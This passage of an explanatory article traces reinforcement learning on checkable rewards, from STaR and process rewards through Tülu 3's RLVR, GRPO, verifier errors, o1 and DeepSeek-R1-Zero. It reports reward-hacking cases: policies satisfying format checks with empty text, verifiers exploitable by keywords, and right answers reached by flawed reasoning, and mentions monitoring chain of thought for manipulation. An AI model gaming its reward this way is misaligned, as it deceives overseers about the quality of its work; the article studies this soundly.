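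Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times the size. On GSM8K, it rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. A model with 3.1% accuracy would solve only about 230 of the 7,473 training problems in the first round, and even the final model had trained on only 28.7% of the full set.

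The loop also keeps bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. This is a particular problem on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess among the five options is right a fifth of the time.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the researchers kept up to 10 correct ones per problem. Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both model sizes they compared, and the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds.

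They also tested whether these solutions were better training material than solutions written by people. The full experiment gave the model's solutions an unfair advantage because it used several of them for each problem but only one from a person. So the researchers took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned from a single human-written solution to each problem, and the other from a single correct model-written solution, chosen at random. The copy trained on the model's solutions still did better.

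Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from text that resembles its own output. That may not fully explain the result, because a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human-written ones. Either way, a developer with problems and an answer key could get better results without paying people to write out the reasoning.

The developer would still need many problems. On a set of 2,342 introductory programming exercises, the first round of training produced most of the gain, and the second made the model worse on new exercises, probably from overfitting.

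### Rewards from running code

Code suits automatic checking because a computer can run it. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), an earlier method rewarded a model for code that compiled, and CodeRL went further by rewarding code that passed tests.

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, gave a program −1 if it failed to compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. They then subtracted the reward for a baseline program, which the model wrote by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the baseline crashed and a sampled program ran but failed a test, the sample's net reward was −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, so training reinforced the sample even though it was wrong. A separate trained model, the critic, estimated how much each token had contributed to the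 result, so that one misplaced space didn't count against a whole program.

The improvement was small. A model with 770 million parameters solved 2.00% of 5,000 test problems from the coding benchmark APPS after supervised fine-tuning, and 2.20%, or 10 more problems, after further training that combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Further training with reinforcement learning alone lowered the result to 1.64%. The full system, which also revised its programs after running example tests, solved 2.69%.

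Later researchers kept the reward and changed other parts of the method. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes RLEF, a 2024 system that used the results of running code to train a model to improve its programs over several turns.

### Should a reward depend on the answer or on each step?

In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks because the answer is correct, while a process reward would penalize the false statement about days.

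The example comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, who compared the two kinds of supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check solutions with right answers and counted how many contained a wrong step. In every case, the model wrote 96 solutions to a test problem, and either a majority vote or a trained reward model selected one:

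| What the model trained on | What selected the solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

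Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on full solutions, while needing only one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the model's reasoning was less reliable. The figures for wrong steps are rough because raters often disagreed. In the first row, the estimate is 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if only one did.

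The outcome reward model was trained only on labels marking whether each solution ended in the right answer. Yet its predictions matched people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

They also found that reinforcement learning worked better with this reward model than with the answer check. When the policy gave a single answer to each problem, it was wrong 31.5% of the time after training with the reward model and 36.4% after training with the check. So in 2022 researchers had experimental grounds for using the answer key to train a reward model rather than to reward the policy directly.

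OpenAI made the strongest case for process rewards in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and a process reward model based on GPT-4 was trained to predict these labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

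Given 1,860 solutions per problem, this model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote did. Given 100 solutions per question from recent science and maths exams, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels, supplied here by the large process reward model, gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman's team thinks Uesato's team found little difference in final answers because it had far fewer step labels, just under 10,000.

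These results gave many people reason to expect that step-by-step supervision would prevail over grading only final answers. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so marking one "wrong" gives little information, while a step label locates the mistake. Process rewards also looked safer, because they reinforce reasoning that people have approved rather than any reasoning that reaches the right answer. OpenAI's results suggested that using them wouldn't reduce performance.

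The OpenAI team tested its reward models only on choosing among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is still learned, so a policy can exploit it like any other learned reward model.

Labelling steps was also expensive, and researchers soon automated it. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) was still developing this approach three months before o1. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models, which score individual steps, typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.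 Work on these models continues, and *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

DeepSeek at first used a learned reward for maths. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 solutions to each of about 144,000 questions. The questions came from sets with known answers, but a trained reward model scored the solutions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning data didn't cover. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model.

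### Why did checked answers not take over sooner?

Weak base models are the best-supported explanation. Zelikman's team found that STaR's loop wouldn't start with GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues used the same basic method with their 70-billion-parameter model and got a GSM8K error rate of 36.4% for single answers, compared with 89% for GPT-J. They credit the better base model, though they also sampled far more solutions during training. By 2024, even small models started from a much higher level. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter base model solved 64.2% of GSM8K problems after extensive pretraining on maths text, while the similar-sized GPT-J had solved 3.1%.

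Lambert likewise reports in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that several sources consider reinforcement learning for reasoning viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. But DeepMind's model was already good enough for school maths in 2022, so weak base models explain the delay better for hard problems than for easy ones.

There is also direct evidence that the compute needed for sampling influenced researchers' choices. Zelikman and colleagues called text generation a bottleneck because ten samples take about ten times as long as one. Singh and colleagues sampled in separate rounds partly because continuous reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. But OpenAI had already used PPO on a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, so a well-funded developer could have paid for similar training on maths if it had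 expected a large enough gain.

Researchers' confidence in process rewards, which score each reasoning step, is well documented in OpenAI's conclusions and in later work on automatic step labels. This confidence may have delayed training on answer checks alone, but that is only an inference. DeepMind's results suggested that a learned reward model worked better than these checks alone, so choosing one was reasonable at the time.

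Limits on answer length may have mattered as well. Cobbe's team capped solutions at 400 tokens and Shao's at 1,024, far below R1-Zero's initial limit of 32,768. A low cap leaves a model little chance to notice a mistake and try another approach. Lambert calls models that can handle long texts a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. But the earlier models were also weaker, so comparing them with R1-Zero can't show how much length mattered by itself.

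A focus on chat products is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it here is indirect. Most requests from InstructGPT's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which a program can't easily check. These requests show what people wanted from OpenAI's models in the early 2020s, but not how OpenAI or its competitors decided what to train for. Lambert adds that some early methods improved maths or coding at the expense of overall performance, which would have made them unattractive for a general assistant. But Singh and colleagues found that their method caused no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult and varied tasks.

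## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards work?

DeepSeek's maths model of early 2024 still learned from a reward model's scores. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI rewarded their Tülu 3 models directly for passing a check, a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### The RLHF objective with a check in it

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model's score with the result of a check. For prompt x and answer y, the reward is:

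R(x, y) = v(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The verifier v returns a fixed number, α, if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The second term is the KL penalty from RLHF, where π is the policy and π₀ is the model this stage started from. Training maximizes the average of R.

Lambert and colleagues set α, the reward for a correct answer, to 10 after pilot experiments. They set β, the weight on the penalty, to 0.05 for their final 8-billion-parameter model. With these values, the penalty cancels the reward only when the log-probability ratio reaches 200. The final policies in OpenAI's summary project, which used the same β, had an average log-probability ratio below 20.

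### What a program can check

Most checks compare a final answer with a known one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 26,000 maths questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, for which the program only has to compare the chosen option with the correct one. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A program can check a proof if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) groups this kind of check with running code against tests.

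For coding problems, DeepSeek used hidden tests, so a program that handled only the examples in the question would fail. The tests measured speed as well as correctness. For 7,655 competition problems without public tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

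A program can also check whether an answer obeys a stated constraint, such as having exactly three paragraphs or including a certain keyword. Tülu 3 uses a checking function for each type of constraint. This extends the method to requests with no single right answer, but the reward measures only whether the response meets the constraint. If a user asks for a poem of under 100 words, the program checks the word count but not the quality of the poem.

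### GRPO step by step

To train on these rewards, an algorithm has to identify which answers did better than expected. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues designed group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to work without a value model. They point out that the reward is usually given only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model to be accurate at every earlier token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, long reasoning makes this even harder because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

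GRPO uses the policy's other answers to the same problem as the point of comparison:

1. Sample a group of G answers to one problem from the current policy.
2. Score each answer, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Make every token in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

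Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If a right answer earned 10 points instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both grow tenfold, so the advantages would stay the same.

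Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a wrong answer's correct steps lose probability along with its mistakes. Much of this cancels out across the group. If all 16 answers open with the same sentence, the 4 right ones push its probability up by 4 × 1.73 and the 12 wrong ones push it down by the same amount, 12 × 0.58. The policy therefore learns mainly from the places where right and wrong answers differ.

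The full objective, which training makes as large as possible, also limits the size of each update:

J = (1/G) Σ min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the new policy's probability for answer i divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as in PPO. D_KL estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because lower values could cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

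GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH using a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. Even then, PPO needed extra memory and computation for a value model.

### Which problems are worth training on?

A group of 16 right answers teaches the policy as little about correctness as a group of 16 wrong ones, because every advantage is zero. Between these extremes, the size of the update depends on how many answers are right:

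| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.87 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but the policy has to produce one first. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% will. Each of R1-Zero's training steps covered 32 problems, so if the policy had solved each of them 1% of the time, about 5 would have produced a learning signal.

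Developers therefore need problems that the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The right set changes during training as the policy starts to solve harder problems and stops failing easier ones. PPO has much the same limitation, because when a policy always succeeds, its value model soon learns to predict that success and the policy no longer beats the prediction. Lambert and colleagues dropped GSM8K from RLVR for their largest model because the model had nearly mastered those problems in the earlier stages.

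### Tülu 3's three stages

Tülu 3 is unusually well documented: the team published its data, its code and the model from each stage. As of 20 November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later applied the recipe to the 405-billion-parameter version.

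This is how it trained the smallest model:

| Stage | Training data | Who or what supplied the signal | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | People and other language models | 192 |
| DPO | 271,409 comparisons | GPT-4o's ratings | 80 |
| RLVR | 29,946 prompts | Checking programs | 520 |

For supervised fine-tuning, the team generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to write many of the others. It also had GPT-4o write about 220,000 maths problems, each for a different persona, such as a machine-learning researcher, to keep them varied. Leaving out the maths demonstrations lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score after this stage from 76.2% to 64.1% on GSM8K and from 31.5% to 23.5% on MATH.

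For the comparisons, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed the instruction. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred answer and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Some pairs included an answer from Tülu's own supervised model. The team used a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the answer's length, to counter the bias towards long answers.

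The team had also tried PPO for preference tuning, where it scored about as well as DPO, or slightly worse, but took roughly 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. The team therefore used DPO for preference tuning and kept PPO for RLVR, where the verifier's result could replace a reward model's score. A reward model still had a small role, because PPO worked best when its value model started as a copy of one. For the 405-billion-parameter policy, the team saved computation by using a value model with only 8 billion parameters. It also suggested trying GRPO in future.

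The RLVR prompts were the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, plus 14,973 instructions with an added constraint. The constraints came from the 25 types in IFEval, which tests whether models obey instructions that a program can check.

Experiments on GSM8K supported running RLVR last, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They compared RLVR starting from a supervised model with RLVR starting from a model that had also gone through DPO. Both models reached the same reward on the training problems, but the supervised model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the DPO model, which was stronger, also usually gave better results on new problems.

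### How much did RLVR add?

These are the scores after each stage, in percent:

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
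| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

RLVR produced modest gains. On the three skills it targeted, the smaller model gained between 1.3 and 3.3 points, compared with 8 to 10 points from DPO. The larger model gained less than a point on each. The overall average rose by 0.4 points for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one. For comparison, changing only the random seed during supervised fine-tuning moved the average by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one.

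DPO came before RLVR, so the easier gains were still available to it. The 70-billion-parameter policy also changed little during RLVR. Its KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1, probably because of a low learning rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on preferences improves maths more than training on verifiable rewards.

The team trained the largest model with RLVR on MATH problems alone, and its MATH score rose from 59.9% to 67.3% in 75 steps. Nearly half of that gain made up for a drop during DPO, which had lowered the score from 63.4% to 59.9%. The score was still rising when the team ran out of computing resources, which suggests that more training would have raised it further.

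Some runs that pushed the smaller model further reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point and usually lowered its average score. With β at 0.01, some policies trained on constraints met them without producing meaningful text. Even at 0.1, a model asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs wrote only "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5". As with ROUGE, using a fixed rule didn't prevent overoptimization, because even an accurate paragraph count measures only a small part of what the user wanted.

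When the team added a reward model's score to the verifier's result on GSM8K, training did worse than with the verifier's result alone, and the average scores were noisier. In a separate experiment, the team sampled new answers to maths problems and trained on a reward model's preferences between them. This brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score, though the team didn't explore the method extensively.

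### Right answers that fail the check

Even a verifier that checks a single number can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive).

When rule-based maths checkers make errors, they are mostly false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that the checkers recognized only 86% of correct answers on average. In a typical case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the problem was to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, and the answer key gave 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker rejected it because it was not written as a fraction. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of false negatives is ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key.

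Finding the answer in the model's output is also a problem. Lambert and colleagues looked for MATH answers in three ways because models often ignored the required format. In their evaluations, this sometimes raised a model's score by as much as 10 points over using one format alone.

A language model can compare answers with the key more flexibly than a rule-based checker, but it may accept wrong ones. In one study of 500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one case, the judge accepted a response that had miscopied the problem and left its answer boxes empty. Training a model specifically to verify answers can improve its accuracy, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that this made the verifier easier to hack.

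Rule-based checkers can produce false positives too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes one that allows errors that are small relative to the size of the answer. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, but rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller.

Verifier errors weaken the signal by narrowing the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the verifier rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct answers and accepts a share ρ⁺ of incorrect ones. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, correct answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and incorrect ones earn ρ⁺. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the signal is multiplied by the difference, 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺. A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones therefore keeps 86% of the signal.

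This calculation assumes that errors are random, but many are systematic, and a policy can learn from those. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) models several kinds. In one, the verifier rejects correct answers in a common format, so the policy learns to avoid that format, which may be harmless. In another, the verifier rewards any answer containing a certain keyword, so the policy can earn reward without solving the problem.

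### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Answer checks also pass solutions that reach the right answer by luck, like the one about Tyrion's masks. On a hard problem, such a solution may be the only one of 16 to pass, which would give it an advantage of +3.87.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training favours sound reasoning as long as it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a quarter of solutions are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the flawed ones. Then 30% of all solutions reach the right answer. Sound solutions get an average advantage of +1.31 and flawed ones −0.44, although each flawed solution with a correct answer gets +1.53. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where guesses are often right.

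In experiments, models rewarded for correct final answers can still reach them through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) reports that such solutions persisted throughout training. They helped at first, when the model could rarely produce a fully correct solution, but may have held it back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.40 for the validity of its reasoning when rewarded only for final answers, and 0.60 when 90% of the reward came from individual steps. When only the steps were rewarded, the model often wrote steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted each other.

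## What did o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero change?

Tülu 3 gained little from its final training stage, which used checked answers. Two months before Tülu 3's release, OpenAI's o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning far more. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported similar results for R1-Zero and explained its method, which was reinforcement learning on checked answers without demonstrations. Lambert describes o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful deployments of this kind of training and writes that the whole AI industry prioritized it soon afterwards.

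### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Its headline test was AIME, a 15-question exam for strong maths students in American high schools. These are the scores on the 2024 exams, in percent:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Majority vote over 64 answers | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |

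o1's score reached 93%, or 13.9 of 15 problems, when it wrote 1,000 answers to each problem and a learned scoring function chose among them. That score would put it among the top 500 students in the United States.

One answer from o1 was far better than a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o. Earlier systems, such as Cobbe and colleagues' trained verifier, used extra computing power to choose among many separate solutions. Separate solutions can't build on one another, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, but a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens per answer. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though it used more tokens in total than R1.

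The improvement was uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 outscored the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. In blind comparisons of answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, people strongly preferred o1-preview for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Training on problems with checkable answers would produce this pattern, though OpenAI did not say it had trained o1 this way.

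OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. The company did not disclose the source of the reward, the training problems, the algorithm or the size of the model.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that such monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. It did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way.

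### Why the curves were a reason to invest

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge described the rise as more or less linear, which corresponds to this formula:

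accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds b percentage points. If b were 15, the first 15-point gain would require 9 extra units of compute, going from 1 to 10. The next 15 points would require another 90 units.

These returns diminish steeply, but they were still better than what developers had seen in preference training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards, further optimization eventually made the policy worse, but OpenAI's graph showed no such decline. Reinforcement learning had also used little compute until then, so developers could still increase it tenfold.

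When OpenAI introduced o3 in April 2025, it reported that large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI's progress over those 18 months came from post-training rather than better pretraining.

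The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it could match the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord at the University of Oxford, uses OpenAI's benchmark data to compare the gains from adding compute in training with the gains from adding it while answering. A gain that takes 100 times as much compute while answering typically takes 10,000 times as much in training, so a tenfold increase in training compute improves results only half as much as a tenfold increase in answering compute. Ord attributes the impressive early gains from training to its very low starting point and expects most later gains to need longer reasoning, which increases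 the compute needed for every answer.

Both analyses are about how long the returns would remain affordable, not whether they existed in 2024. Lambert reports that post-training's share of compute grew, so developers clearly thought the returns were worth pursuing.

### Why DeepSeek left out demonstrations

OpenAI's graphs don't show what kind of reward produced the gains. R1-Zero provides much better evidence on this because DeepSeek described the rewards it used. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and applied reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

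DeepSeek's researchers argued that human examples cap a model's performance, much as Meta's team had said of its annotators. They also objected that written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. A demonstrator's solution to the baker's problem goes straight from 72 rolls to 22, even if the demonstrator first got 62, doubted it and multiplied again. A model that imitates such solutions is trained on few examples of recovering from an error.

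The argument is plausible, but results from R1's development give it only mixed support. One intermediate version trained on a few thousand demonstrations before reinforcement learning. It scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but 63.5% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, well above R1-Zero's 50.0%. Those demonstrations came largely from R1-Zero's reasoning, which people and another model had rewritten to make it readable. The comparison therefore doesn't test the ordinary human solutions that DeepSeek's argument is about.

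### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The researchers began each prompt with a short instruction to write the reasoning first and then the answer. They gave the model no advice on how to reason, such as to check its work, because they wanted to see which habits would develop without it.

The model received an accuracy reward from the rule-based checks and a format reward for placing its reasoning between two specified markers. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound, clear or pleasant to read.

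The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps of GRPO. This took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure covers only this run, not the base model's pretraining or earlier experiments.

The RLHF teams measured the KL penalty from a fixed starting model. DeepSeek instead periodically replaced its reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how quickly the policy changed but not how far it could eventually move. This would have been risky with a learned reward model but is less of a problem when answers are checked against a key.

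### How well R1-Zero did

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 30 problems in the two AIME 2024 exams rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 64 answers per problem raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised paper; the January 2025 version gives 71.0% for single answers and the same figure for voting.

DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model but went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a general assistant. The table compares it with R1-Zero and o1, in percent:

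| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 39.2 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 answers | – | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 |

R1-Zero roughly matched o1 in maths and science but was clearly worse at coding. Most of its improvement on MATH came from hard problems. Accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

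Some of the test problems might have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million maths texts, but it acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is a cleaner test because it is newer than the base model's training data. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so memorized answers can't explain the whole improvement.

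### Why its answers grew longer

During training, R1-Zero's average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although neither reward was given for doing so.

A reward based only on the final answer can produce this habit indirectly. Suppose a fifth of the model's answers to a problem include a check. If 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others, the overall success rate is 44%. GRPO's formula then gives answers with a check an average advantage of +0.32, and those without one −0.08. Training therefore makes checking more common. If checking didn't improve accuracy, answers that included it would have no such advantage.

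DeepSeek tracked ten words that often signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so this rise is weaker evidence of increased reflection than it sounds. The timing of "wait" is more informative. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

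The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached an equation containing x⁴. It then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers called it an aha moment for themselves too. In an appendix, they caution that the later R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

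The January version of the paper says the growth in answer length did not result from external adjustments. But according to the revised version, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped then. The model's answers had already been getting longer, so the new limit let that growth continue rather than starting it. It may also have contributed to the late rise in the model's use of "wait".

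### Correct answers that were hard to read

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages, sometimes within a single answer. The part meant for the reader gave only the final answer. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing arose because the base model had trained mostly on Chinese and English text. A solution that switched between them still earned full reward if it reached the right number and used the required markers.

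To see whether a reward could fix this, DeepSeek ran an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a reward for keeping to one language, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept its language consistent and left its maths results about the same, but made its coding slightly worse. This small loss of accuracy helps explain why a model rewarded only for accuracy and format drifted away from readable reasoning.

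DeepSeek treated R1-Zero as a research model and used some of its reasoning to prepare the demonstrations for R1, the version meant for users.

### How much did R1-Zero owe to people?

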